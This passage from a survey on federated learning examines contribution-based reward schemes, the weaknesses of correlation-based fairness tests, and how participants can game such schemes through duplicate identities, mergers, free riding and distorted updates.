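The theorem requires that reward rates not fall too fast, and this condition always holds because every participant's average contains at least one of the N updates. Contribution therefore affects how quickly a participant's model reaches the optimum, but not where it ends up. The rewards approach those the power rule gives for ρ = 0.

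Wu and colleagues reply that training stops after a finite number of rounds and that a participant who leaves early won't have the best model. Lin and colleagues even treat long-run equality as a goal. But a federation that wants lasting differences between participants' models has to stop training before the models converge, so the length of training affects how unequal the rewards are.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Fifty participants with datasets of different sizes trained a model to recognise 100 kinds of images. Without the recovery step, a participant that contributed very little received a model with an accuracy of 4.6% when κ = 0 and 19.2% when κ = 0.8. With κ fixed at 0.5, raising q from 0 to 0.01 improved the participants' models but lowered the correlation between reward and contribution from 0.88 to 0.61.

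Wu and colleagues observed that the low contributor's model got worse again after each recovery, because the contributor went back to receiving poor updates. But a participant doesn't have to keep applying those updates. Over 1,000 rounds with q = 0.01, it receives about ten complete reference models and can save each one. At the end, its latest copy would be about 100 rounds old on average, and may be almost as good as the final model if progress has slowed by then. Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to adding noise after training. Tastan and colleagues similarly argue that the recovery step helps free riders.

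### One network that works at several widths

Tastan and colleagues avoid unequal updates by training a single network that still works after the server removes part of it. A neural network consists of layers of computing units, and its width is the number of units in each layer. In such a network, called slimmable, the quarter-width version is part of the half-width version, which is part of the full network. Halving the width removes about three quarters of the connections between two layers, because both layers lose half their units.

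An ordinary network usually fails if someone deletes half of its units, so Aequa has to train the narrow versions as well:

1. The server sends the full network to every participant.
2. At each local training step, a participant picks a random width between a minimum and the full width. It updates the full network and the version with that width.
3. The server averages the results as in ordinary federated learning.
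4. When training ends, each participant receives a version whose width depends on its contribution.

All participants start each round from the same model, so errors from weaker models can't spread. The extra work is moderate. On a dataset of handwriting from 3,597 people, a round took 55 seconds instead of 42, and the participants sent no more data than usual.

Participants train the full network in every round, so they could copy it. Tastan and colleagues therefore assume that each participant trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The scheme depends on every participant having such hardware and on nobody breaking into it.

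They also describe a version without this requirement. During training, the server sends each participant a network whose width is proportional to its running contribution score, and the highest scorer gets the full network. To compare participants fairly, the server scores only their changes to the narrowest version, which is the only part everyone trains.

This has two drawbacks. The outer units learn only from high scorers' data, and work on those units doesn't count towards anyone's score. If a hospital with rare cases gets a low score, its data can affect only the core of the network, even in the version the other hospitals receive.

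*FedRAC* (2026) addresses the uneven training of units. It also gives participants parts of a network according to their reputations, but it prioritizes units that have had less training so far, so that every unit is trained enough. It adjusts reputations during training to give low contributors better models early on, when, according to the paper, existing methods give them too little. The selection of units presumably changes from round to round, in which case a participant could save different parts and try to combine them. With nested widths, by contrast, a low contributor sees the outer units only if its score rises.

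### How Aequa assigns the widths

After training, the server knows the accuracy of the network at each width. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of the version that participant i receives and $c_i$ its contribution score, for which Tastan and colleagues mostly use standalone accuracy. The participant's gain is $a_i - c_i$. The server looks for the allocation that minimises

$$f(a) = -\frac{\text{mean gain}}{\text{variance of the gains}+\epsilon}$$

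where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Nobody may have a negative gain, which ensures individual rationality when $c_i$ is standalone accuracy. The server searches by simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse allocation, though less and less often as the search goes on.

The answer is easy to find without a search if every accuracy is available. A very small variance makes f extremely low, so the best allocation gives everyone practically the same gain. The top contributor can't get more than the full network's accuracy, u, so the largest gain that everyone can share is $u - c_{max}$. Therefore

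$$a_i \approx c_i + (u - c_{max})$$

For the three hospitals, the joint model has an accuracy of 92%, and the standalone models of A, B and C have accuracies of 74%, 74% and 62%. Each hospital gains 18 points over its standalone model, so A and B get the full joint model and C gets a version with 80% accuracy, worth 30 points. Under the power rule, C gets a model worth at least 33.6 points.

For two participants, balanced reciprocity requires equal gains, so it agrees with Aequa's allocation. With three or more, the two rules differ because Aequa's allocation depends only on standalone accuracy, not on what pairs and larger groups can do together. Sim and colleagues rejected standalone accuracy as a measure of contribution. C's data are more useful to A than B's are, but C gets no credit for this.

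A federation could also use another measure for $c_i$, such as Shapley values. The hospitals' Shapley values are 15, 15 and 12, so C would be 3 points behind the others and get a model worth 39 points. This is closer to equality than the proportional rule, even though both use the same Shapley values. But $a_i - c_i$ is a participant's gain from joining only when $c_i$ is its standalone accuracy, so with Shapley values, requiring a positive difference would no longer guarantee individual rationality.

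Tastan and colleagues prove that the top contributor gets the full network, that the rewards have a correlation of exactly 1 with the contribution scores, and that the search eventually finds the best allocation. The correlation is exactly 1 because every participant gains the same amount, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change their spacing. This result assumes that a version of the network exists for every level of accuracy, whereas a real server can choose from only a limited number of widths.

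They also give a convergence theorem for training, which assumes bowl-shaped losses and bounds the loss of the shared network. It doesn't show how much accuracy a narrower version loses. Experiments show that performance falls smoothly and predictably as the network gets narrower.

### How closely each method can hit a target

Sim and colleagues' server had all the data, so they could search for the amount of noise that gave each model exactly its target worth. The federated methods instead control the number of entries, updates or units.

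| Method | What the server varies | Number of possible settings | When the top contributor gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | entries of the total update | one for each parameter | if it ranks first in every round |
| Wu and colleagues | other participants' updates in the average | one for each other participant | if it reaches the ceiling |
| Tastan and colleagues | width of the final network | one for each width the server tests | always |

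Sparsified downloads offer the finest control in theory, since the server can add or remove a single entry. But the server can't tell from the formula how much of the improvement a given number of entries will provide. In the two-parameter example, half of the entries could give a participant either 51% or 94% of it.

Averaging over a subset is very coarse in a small federation. With three hospitals, the server can include one or both of the others in a hospital's average. Suppose it uses Shapley values as contributions and sets the ceiling at 15. C's reward rate with κ = 0 is then 12/15 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 2 rounds up to 2, so C gets the same updates as A and B. With the recommended κ of 0.5, any hospital that contributes more than a quarter of the ceiling gets all the updates. The method makes finer distinctions in a federation of 50, the size Wu and colleagues tested.

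Aequa provides networks of many widths, but they cover a limited range of quality. On CIFAR-10, a network with a quarter of the full width had an accuracy in the mid-80s, compared with about 90% at full width and 10% for guessing. If a participant has half of the top contributor's Shapley value, the power rule at ρ = 1 sets a target of about 50% accuracy, far below the accuracy at any available width. The quarter-width network is the right reward for this participant only if ρ is about 0.1. Tastan and colleagues lowered the minimum width to a tenth in some experiments, which extends the range downwards.

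Within that range, Aequa is the best suited to a Shapley rule, because the server can test every version before handing any out. The server could drop the equal-gains formula, calculate each participant's target with the power rule, and choose the width whose worth is closest to that target. Xu and colleagues' server could do something similar during training. It has the common starting point and everything it has sent since, so it can reconstruct each participant's model, test it, and send more or fewer entries in the next round. But this would bring back the need for agreed test data.

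## Testing whether model quality follows contribution

A server that sets a target quality for each participant's model could check how close each delivered model comes to its target. Published experiments mostly use a looser test by checking whether participants with better standalone models also receive better models.

Lyu and colleagues proposed this test in 2020. Each participant first trains alone and gets a model with accuracy $s_i$. It then joins the federation and ends up with a model of accuracy $a_i$. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two lists,

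$$\text{corr}(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages. The correlation is 1 if the pairs lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. Some papers multiply it by 100.

### Results since 2021

Xu and colleagues ran the test with 5 to 20 participants on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and two collections of film reviews. They gave participants equal numbers of images, unequal numbers, or different numbers of classes, from one to all ten. Their scheme's correlation was between 0.83 and 1.00 in every setting. With ten participants and unequal shares of CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 43% when participants trained alone to about 60% under the scheme.

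Where dataset sizes differed, however, setting each participant's download by its number of records gave correlations from 0.92 to 1.00, about as good as those from the cosine scores. The cosine scores were clearly better when participants had different numbers of classes, where counting records gave correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They were also much better on equally divided CIFAR-10, where counting records gave −0.23, but record counts can't distinguish participants whose datasets are the same size.

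Later studies found much lower correlations for the cosine scheme.

| Study | Participants | Cosine scheme | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 5 to 20 | 0.83 to 1.00 | (the same) |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 | −0.80 to 0.86 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Yu and colleagues, images | 10 | −0.04 to 0.69 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Yu and colleagues, health records | US states | 0.46 | 0.78 |

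Wu and colleagues compared five methods in 29 combinations of dataset and split. Their own method had the highest correlation in 15 of them, and the cosine scheme had the highest in none. These studies used different networks and splits from the 2021 paper, so they aren't exact replications. In the closest match, CIFAR-10 with ten participants and unequal dataset sizes, Xu and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.99 for the cosine scheme, while Yu and colleagues measured 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.26 over three runs.

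The method of Yu and colleagues doesn't score contributions. Each participant trains its own model on its own data and teaches it to imitate the shared model's predictions. A model trained this way probably keeps many of the standalone model's strengths and weaknesses, so a high correlation can occur without a reward scheme.

Tastan and colleagues report near-perfect correlations for Aequa, but its allocation rule is built to produce them when standalone accuracy is the contribution score. The test therefore shows that Aequa can deliver models of the intended quality, but not that the intended quality was right. The accuracy figures are more informative. When participants had similar data, Aequa's models reached 98.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.7% for ordinary federated averaging and 90.6% for the cosine scheme.

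Several papers from 2026 test contribution scores instead of the models participants receive. Cheng and colleagues compare their scores with exact Shapley values, and Ukaye and colleagues compare their entropy scores with standalone accuracy. *CoRe-Fed* and Kuznetsov and Wang evaluate a single shared model. *Federated Inference* (2026) studies participants who combine the answers of finished models and takes each model's own accuracy as the ideal basis for its reward. With five participants and very uneven data, rewards based on agreement or confidence were far from those based on accuracy and did not consistently improve on equal shares.

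Pearson correlation can also be used to compare estimated Shapley values with true ones, as the survey by Mukhtiar and colleagues describes. A high correlation in that test is not evidence about the models participants received.

### A correlation of 0.99 without any rewards

One result in the 2021 comparison is hard to explain. For CIFAR-10 split by class, Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 98.75 out of 100 for ordinary federated averaging, although its server sends every participant the same model. If they had tested that model on one set of images, every $a_i$ would be equal and the correlation formula would give zero divided by zero. But the participants' reported accuracies averaged 32% and the highest was 47%, so they must come from different models or different test sets.

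It seems unlikely that the participants' models were tested on different test sets. In the version with handwritten digits, ten participants have between one and ten classes each, or 5.5 on average. Their standalone models have an average accuracy of 53% and the best reaches 92%, about what we would expect if each were tested on all ten digits. If each model had been tested only on its own classes, the participant with one class would have scored close to 100%.

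More likely, participants trained the shared model further on their own data before the test. If a participant has only three kinds of image, this training can make the model much worse at recognising the other seven, which would bring back the standalone ranking. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was indeed 32%, almost the same as the 31% without collaboration. Wu and colleagues deliberately tested federated averaging followed by local training, and its correlation was 1.00 on photographs of house numbers with three classes per participant.

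This explanation doesn't fit the results on the digits, where federated averaging also nearly matched standalone training in average and highest accuracy but had a correlation of only 0.24. The main text of the 2021 paper doesn't specify at which step of a round the accuracy was measured. Regardless, the 0.99 isn't evidence that federated averaging rewards contribution. The cosine scheme's correlation of over 0.99 in the same setting is also weak evidence that its rewards work, since local training could have produced much of it.

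### Differences that the correlation hides

The correlation stays the same if we add a constant to every received accuracy or multiply them all by a positive number. If three participants have standalone accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1 whether they receive models with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% or of 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.2%. A reward scheme can therefore get a perfect score even if it gives everyone almost equally accurate models.

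For hospitals A, B and C, the test gives the same result for every positive exponent in the power rule. A and B have equal standalone accuracies and always receive equally good models, while C has a lower standalone accuracy and receives a worse model. The correlation is therefore exactly 1 whether C's model is worth 33.6 points or 41.9.

One unusual participant can also dominate the correlation. Suppose five participants have standalone accuracies of 40%, 41%, 42%, 43% and 80%, and receive models with accuracies of 63%, 62%, 61%, 60% and 85%. The first four are in reverse order, but the correlation is 0.985 because the fifth is so far ahead in both lists. Splits with very unequal dataset sizes can easily produce this pattern.

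When participants are nearly equal, the result depends heavily on chance. If the two lists are unrelated, their correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for n participants, which is 0.33 for ten and 0.14 for fifty. With ten participants, chance alone could easily produce a correlation as far from zero as the −0.46 that Xu and colleagues report for federated averaging on equally divided digits and take as a sign of poor fairness. With twenty participants and equal shares, their own scheme's correlation was 0.84, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.97 as they raised β in steps from 1 to 2, which looks more like noise than an effect of β.

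Wu and colleagues had fifty participants, so chance should affect their results less. When they divided images evenly at random, the cosine scheme's correlations were between −0.04 and 0.08, while their own method's were between 0.39 and 0.71. But if hospitals have nearly equal data, a consortium might reasonably prefer a scheme that ignores the small differences between them.

### Participants who are weak alone but valuable to others

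Standalone accuracy is one of the two simple measures that Sim and colleagues rejected in favour of the Shapley value. Judging a Shapley-based scheme by standalone accuracy can therefore penalise the scheme for working as intended.

In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, where worth is measured as accuracy gained, Z has the weakest standalone model but greatly improves the models of the other two.

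| Participant | Standalone accuracy | Shapley value | Accuracy received at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 15.3 | 89.6% |
| Y | 60% | 12.8 | 83.1% |
| Z | 55% | 17.8 | 96.0% |

These rewards are exactly proportional to the Shapley values, but their correlation with standalone accuracy is −0.33. A scheme that gave Z the worst model could have a correlation of 1 with standalone accuracy.

A Maverick, the only participant with data from some class, is an extreme case. If it has data from only one of ten classes, its standalone model will get about 10% of a balanced test right, however valuable its data are to the others. Giving it a good model would usually lower the correlation.

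The test works better when participants have the same kind of data in different amounts, because more records then usually mean both a better standalone model and a larger contribution. But in that case the server could just count records instead of computing Shapley values.

### Participants who lose by joining

Correlation also fails to show whether collaboration helped anyone. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *CYCle*, give the example of two participants with standalone accuracies of 60% and 80%, who receive models with accuracies of 70% and 70.1%. The correlation is 1, although the first participant gains 10 points and the second loses 9.9. (With only two participants, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.)

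They first consider correlating standalone accuracy with each participant's gain, $G_i = a_i - s_i$. This would require the stronger participant to gain more, which is difficult when its model is already good. If the first participant rises from 60% to 70%, the second would have to rise from 80% to over 90%. They instead propose two figures, the mean collaboration gain and the collaboration gain spread:

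$$\text{MCG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i G_i,\qquad \text{CGS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (G_i-\text{MCG})^2}$$

A good scheme should have a high mean gain and a low spread. The argument for this uses a standard inequality. If gains have a positive mean μ and a standard deviation ν, the chance that a participant gains nothing or loses is at most $\nu^2/(\nu^2+\mu^2)$. For example, if the mean gain is 10 points and the standard deviation is 5, this chance is at most 20%.

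The two approaches can rank outcomes very differently. The table shows four possible outcomes for participants with standalone accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Outcome | Accuracies received (%) | Correlation | Mean gain | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 5 points | 55, 65, 75 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Large but uneven gains | 88, 87, 89 | 0.5 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Equal gains | 70, 80, 90 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
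| The same model for all | 90, 90, 90 | undefined | 20 | 10 |

The first outcome scores higher on correlation than the second, even though everyone loses in the first and gains at least 9 points in the second. The mean gain shows that the second is better. The spread alone would not, because the spread is also perfect when everyone loses equally.

The new measures also have a weakness, because a scheme can reduce the spread just by withholding improvements from the participants who would gain most. In the last two rows, equal gains have the lower spread, but no participant is better off than with the common model, and two are worse off.

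### How often this happens in experiments

Besides the correlation, Wu and colleagues report the share of participants who receive a model at least as accurate as their standalone model. Their method had the highest share, or tied for it, in 24 of the 29 settings, and the share was 100% in 17 of them.

Correlation did not reliably predict how many participants would be at least as well off as they would have been alone. On CIFAR-10 with three classes per participant, the method with the highest correlation, 0.88, achieved this for only 1% of participants. Wu and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.63 and achieved it for 46%. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues measured contribution by how often a participant took part. The cosine scheme's models had a correlation of 0.90 with this measure, but their average accuracy was 6% and none matched the participant's standalone model. Wu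 and colleagues' method had a similar correlation, 0.94, but an average accuracy of 44%, and every participant received a model at least as good as its standalone one.

Yu and colleagues' results on health records show the same problem in a more realistic setting. Standalone models averaged 70.4% accuracy. Nine of the ten collaborative methods lowered this average, including one with a correlation of 0.71, whose models averaged 68.3%. Only their own method raised it, to 71.2%.

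In the *CYCle* experiments, the participant with the most data often ended up with a worse model. Five participants split CIFAR-10, and in one setting the largest had 80% of the images. The cosine scheme's mean gain there was 0.8 points, with a spread of 9.3. If the other four gained equally, these figures imply that they each gained about 5 points while the largest participant lost about 16. Tastan and colleagues confirm that the competing fairness schemes made the largest contributor's model worse, even though unequal rewards are supposed to attract that participant.

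*CYCle* has no central server. Participants learn from each other's predictions and share more often with those whose predictions have helped them. Everyone gained in these experiments, but the gains could be small. When one participant had 60% of the data, the mean gain was 2.8 points with a spread of 1.4, compared with 16.3 and 9.1 under ordinary federated averaging. If we again assume that the four smaller participants gained equally, they gained about 20 points each under federated averaging, and the largest gained almost nothing. The lower spread under *CYCle* therefore came mostly from much smaller gains for the small participants.

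The list of each participant's accuracy before and after joining shows details that any single summary leaves out. With five or ten participants, a paper can print the full list.

### Missing tests

In all these experiments, the researchers divided existing datasets among simulated participants. Some of the divisions are realistic, such as patient records split by US state, or the 23,247 skin images from six medical centres on which Tastan and colleagues also tested *CYCle*. But the simulated participants couldn't choose whether to join, what data to contribute, or whether to leave when they received a poor model, so the experiments don't test whether unequal rewards would change what real hospitals do.

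The models were also small. Most had a few convolutional layers, and the largest these studies describe for their main image tests is ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters. The health-record study used a two-layer recurrent network. It is unclear whether withholding updates or narrowing the network would produce the same differences in quality with a large language model, particularly if participants start from a capable public model and can improve it on their own.

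These comparisons also omit the most direct test of a Shapley-based scheme. With five participants, a researcher could train a model for each of the 31 coalitions, calculate the Shapley values from the results, and use the power rule to set a target for each participant. They could then run the federated scheme and report how many points each delivered model is from its target. Repeating this with several random seeds would take a few hundred training runs, which is feasible for networks of this size.

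## False identities, mergers, free riding and hidden updates

The Shapley axioms state how to divide credit given the worth of each group of participants. They don't guarantee that a scheme is incentive compatible, meaning that honest effort is each participant's best choice, at least when everyone else is honest. The worths themselves depend on how participants behave, and a participant might register twice, pose as a single party with a partner, contribute less than it could, or distort what it uploads.

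### A hospital that joins twice

Suppose only hospitals A and C take part, and C has grown as large as A. Each can make a model worth 24 points alone, and together they can make one worth 36, so each has a Shapley value of (24 + 12)/2 = 18. A now registers again under another name, using a copy of its records. Each of A's identities adds 24 points if it arrives first, 12 if only C has arrived, and nothing if the other identity is already there. Each identity's Shapley value is therefore 24/3 + 12/6 = 10. A's total rises to 20, and C's value falls to 16.

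If the 36 points are money, A has gained 2 at C's expense. With k identities, A's total is 24 − 12/(k + 1), which rises towards its standalone worth of 24 as k grows.

With model rewards at ρ = 1, A loses instead. C now has the largest Shapley value and gets the joint model, while each of A's identities gets a model worth 36 × 10/16 = 22.5 points. A had the 36-point model before the copying. Two 22.5-point models don't add up to a 45-point one, and each is worse than the 24-point model A could train alone. Lowering ρ to about 0.86 would bring each of A's models up to 24 points, but A would still be 12 points worse off than if it had joined once.

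The same thing happens whenever worth counts the distinct types of case that a coalition's data cover. The Shapley value then splits the credit for each type equally among the participants who have it. If A copies a type to a second identity, A's first identity loses part of its share, and a rival loses the same amount if it has that type and nothing otherwise. If A was already behind the top contributor, its first identity's Shapley value therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the top contributor's.

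However, this reasoning assumes that A's two models contain the same information. Under the method of Wu and colleagues, a participant with a reward rate of 0.5 receives a random half of the other participants' updates in each round. Two identities at that rate would together receive about three quarters of those updates. Adding noise to the rewards has a similar weakness if the server draws the noise separately for each identity, since averaging the two models' predictions would cancel some of the noise.

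### Preventing copies from raising payments

Most research on this problem assumes that the reward is money. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove that copying data never lowers a player's total Shapley payment if data have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to the original. They call a payment rule replication-robust if copying never raises the player's total payment.

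The Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally, passes this test for a single copy. A receives 18 points before the copying and 9 for each of its two identities afterwards. But C's Banzhaf value falls from 18 to 15, so the values no longer add up to 36. If the hospitals divide a fixed sum of 36 in proportion to their Banzhaf values, the copying raises A's payment from 18 to 19.6.

A participant can also gain by splitting its data without copying anything. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two providers whose data are worth nothing separately and 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider divides its data between two identities, and all three pieces are necessary, each identity gets 1/3, which gives that provider a total of 2/3. So no rule can give every registered identity its exact Shapley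 value and also prevent participants from gaining by such splits.

This conclusion depends on adding up the identities' payments. With model rewards, the three identities would tie and everyone would receive the joint model, just as before the split.

Charging for each identity is one way to deter copies. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market in which every party receives the joint model and pays for its improvement over the party's standalone model. The market divides these payments among the parties using a Shapley value that counts both the quality of the model and how much each party gains from it.

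If A and C join honestly, each pays for a 12-point improvement and gets 12 back. If A joins twice, it pays for the improvement twice, or 24 in all. The market collects 36, and A's two identities get half of that, 18, so A loses 6. Ohrimenko and colleagues prove robustness for data that become more useful as others join, though they note that this condition isn't necessary. A's and C's data overlap, so each becomes less useful when the other joins.

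Burnat and Davidson instead group similar records and calculate a Shapley value for each group, training on only one representative record from each. In tests with artificial data, copying multiplied the attacker's payment by 1.74 under the ordinary Shapley value and by 0.96 under the grouped version. The method doesn't detect a participant that splits dissimilar records between its identities. It also requires comparing records, which a federated server never receives.

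### Two participants who pose as one

Model rewards discourage copying but encourage mergers. Suppose three parties have data worth 10, 5 and 5, with no overlap. Their Shapley values are then also 10, 5 and 5, and the joint model is worth 20. At ρ = 1, the large party gets the joint model and each small party gets a model worth 10.

If the two small parties register as one, their combined Shapley value is 10, equal to the large party's. The merged party receives the joint model and copies it, so both members now have a model worth 20, although neither their data nor the joint model has changed. If the reward were money, they would gain nothing by merging, because they would receive 10 between them either way.

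The stability condition doesn't prevent this. The two small parties would gain by staying and merging, but not by leaving, since the 10-point model they could make together is what each already gets. A smaller ρ weakens the incentive to merge, but only ρ = 0 removes it. At ρ = 0.5, for example, each small party would get about 14 points without merging.

Mergers can hurt the participants left outside. In the original hospital table, where C's data are worth only 12 points, C gets a model worth 33.6. If A and B merge, their joint Shapley value is 30 and C's reward falls to 42 × 12/30 = 16.8. A and B gain no accuracy because they already had the best model, but if they compete with C, they might still merge to weaken it. If A and C merge instead, C's reward rises from 33.6 to 42, while B's drops from 42 to about 23, slightly below B's standalone worth.

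The defenses against copying don't help against mergers. The Banzhaf values in the 10, 5 and 5 example are the same as the Shapley values, so A and B would gain just as much by merging. Grouping participants with similar data could make the problem worse, because a server that treated A and B as one participant would cut C's reward to 16.8 even if A and B hadn't agreed to merge.

Passing on a received model works much like merging. The large party could sell a copy to each small party for any price below what 10 extra points are worth to the buyer. All three would then have the joint model, and the large party's own reward would stay the same. A bank would be unlikely to sell the better model to a rival, but hospitals in different cities might share freely. Unless contracts or protected hardware prevent copying, unequal rewards are therefore most likely to last where participants compete.

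### Free riding

The simplest form of exploitation is to contribute little. *Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Kong, Li and Zhou, 2022) describes a free rider that trains on only a few of its records while the federation runs, then improves the finished model on all of them. It gets nearly the whole benefit while giving up little, but if every participant does the same, there is hardly any joint model to improve.

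In Kong and colleagues' remedy, the server ranks the uploaded models on a validation set and gives each participant the average of its own model and all those ranked below it. Training on more data should move a participant up the ranking and give it access to more models. Kong and colleagues prove that participants contribute at least as much as under the ordinary scheme, assuming that the server measures quality perfectly and that more data always means a better model. But the second-place participant misses only the best model, and the winner's model is averaged with even the worst ones.

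*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) calculates how much data each participant would choose to collect. It assumes that all participants draw from the same population, that accuracy $a(m)$ rises ever more slowly with the number of records $m$, and that each record costs participant $i$ a fixed amount $c_i$. Each participant maximizes accuracy minus cost. On its own, it would collect $m_i^*$ records, the point where the accuracy gained from one more record equals its cost.

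Suppose ten identical hospitals can train a model with an accuracy of 90 − 40/m percent from m thousand records. Collecting a thousand records costs a hospital the equivalent of 10 points of accuracy. A hospital working alone collects 2,000 records and reaches 70%, for a net benefit of 70 − 20 = 50.

If the server gives everyone the joint model, the ten hospitals together still collect only 2,000 records, and the model stays at 70%. Past that point, no hospital gains enough from another record to cover the cost of collecting it. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free riding. If costs differ, only the participant with the lowest cost collects anything.

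### Accuracy shaping

Their solution, accuracy shaping, makes the quality of a participant's model depend on how much data it contributes:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i\le m_i^*\\ a(m_i^*)+(c_i+\varepsilon)(m_i-m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^*<m_i<m_i^{max}\\ a\big(\sum_j m_j\big) & \text{if } m_i\ge m_i^{max}\end{cases}$$

A participant that contributes no more data than it would have collected anyway gets no help from the others. Beyond that point, each extra record improves its model by an amount worth slightly more (by ε) than the record costs to collect. This continues until the participant contributes $m_i^{max}$ records and receives the full joint model.

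In the example, each hospital now collects about 3,900 records, for a total of about 39,000, and all ten receive a model with 89% accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no feasible scheme can bring in more data while leaving each participant at least as well off as it would be alone.

Everyone ends up with the best model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to give a free rider a worse one. The Shapley schemes instead take the participants' data as given, and a participant with less valuable data gets a worse model even if it contributed everything it had. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that these schemes' guarantees assume participants are already willing to contribute their data.

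However, accuracy shaping leaves the hospitals no better off than working alone. Each pays 39 for its records and gets 89% accuracy, so its net benefit is still 50. Under the ordinary scheme, if the ten split the 2,000 records equally, each would pay only 2 for 70% accuracy, a net benefit of 68. The hospitals would therefore prefer the federation with free riding.

Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that participants keep none of the surplus, which is used to make the model more accurate and so benefits the people it serves. This makes sense for a government that wants safer self-driving cars, one of their examples, but is less attractive to a group of hospitals choosing its own rules.

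The mechanism also requires the server to know what a record costs each participant, although the paper describes a more expensive version for unknown costs. If a project is too costly for anyone to start alone, everyone contributing nothing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by changing its choice alone. Every record also has to be equally useful, which excludes hospitals with different patients.

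*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) drops this last assumption and lets each participant care about accuracy on its own cases. Suppose there are two types of case, and 98% of one clinic's patients have the first type while 98% of another's have the second. Both clinics need a model that handles both types. If each contributes one record, there is a 96% chance that the two records cover both types. But if the second clinic contributes nothing, the first needs about 50 records on average to cover both.

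This wasteful arrangement can also be an equilibrium, since the second clinic has no reason to start contributing and the first can't meet its target with less. In other cases, no equilibrium exists unless participants choose at random. Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner divide the work at close to the lowest total cost and pay each participant exactly what its records cost. Participants then can't gain by misreporting what kind of data they have. Unlike the Shapley value, this payment doesn't depend on how much the records improve the model.

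### Distorting what the server receives

A participant that contributes plenty of data can also mislead the server about its worth. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that applies when the server measures worth by retraining a model for every coalition. After the joint model has been trained, the server still relies on participants to help train the models for smaller coalitions. A participant can raise its measured worth by using better data in the coalitions that count in its favor and worse data in those that count against it.

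In the example where A and C are worth 24 each alone and 36 together, A's Shapley value is half of v(A) + v(AC) − v(C). Suppose A withholds some records from joint training but uses them when the server asks it to train alone, raising v(A) to 30. A's Shapley value then rises from 18 to 21, and C's falls from 18 to 15. At ρ = 1, A still gets the joint model, but C's reward drops from 36 points to 25.7.

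The attack works against every measure that is a weighted sum of coalition worths. In experiments, it raised a participant's Shapley value by up to 210%. Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, under which truthful training is a participant's best strategy. The server can also avoid this attack by reconstructing worths from updates it already holds, because participants then have no further training runs to manipulate.

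Those updates may also be dishonest. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) show that participants with different data have a reason to exaggerate their updates, even if each wants only an accurate model for itself. In their example, four participants train a model with one parameter, whose best value is 0 for the first participant and 2 for the third. If all four are honest, the parameter settles at 1.25. If the first participant triples its gradients, the parameter settles at 0.94, which lowers that participant's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third's from 3.69 to 5.39.

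Rescaling all updates to the same length, as the cosine method does, would block this trick, but a participant could still change its update's direction. Chakarov and colleagues instead use payments between participants. Under their rule, a participant's best response to honest partners is to send updates close to its honest ones.

Witt and colleagues also reward honesty, by comparing participants' answers with each other instead of with a test set. For example, when two participants label the same images, each earns 1 point per shared image if their labels match, and loses 1 point if their labels for two unrelated images match. Someone who labels everything "healthy" earns nothing on average from a partner who labels honestly, because their labels are equally likely to match on shared and unrelated images. Another version compares the signs of the participants' updates, parameter by parameter.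 In a simplified setting with two possible labels, honest work earns the most as long as fewer than half of the participants deviate.

### When the server can't see individual updates

Most methods for scoring contributions require the server to examine each participant's update. But updates can reveal private records, so many federations use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. For example, participants A and B can agree on a secret random number, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random number cancels out when the server adds the updates.

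The server can then test only the model from before the round and the new joint model. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues explain that a participant can test two more models because it knows its own update. It can add the update to the old model to measure its own worth alone, or subtract it from the new model to measure the worth of everyone else together.

Their first score, Fair-Private, averages a participant's standalone worth and its leave-one-out credit:

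$$\alpha_i=\tfrac12\big[v(\{i\})+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

The server then rescales the scores to add up to v(N). For the three hospitals, the scores are 15, 15 and 12, exactly their Shapley values. They match because what A adds falls in a straight line from 24 to 6, so the average of those two figures is its Shapley value. The match is only approximate when three or more participants interact in ways that pairwise interactions don't account for.

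Participants can manipulate Fair-Private because they report their own results. If A claims a standalone worth of 34 instead of 24, its score before rescaling rises from 15 to 20. At ρ = 1, B's model then drops from 42 points to 31.5 and C's from 33.6 to 25.2.

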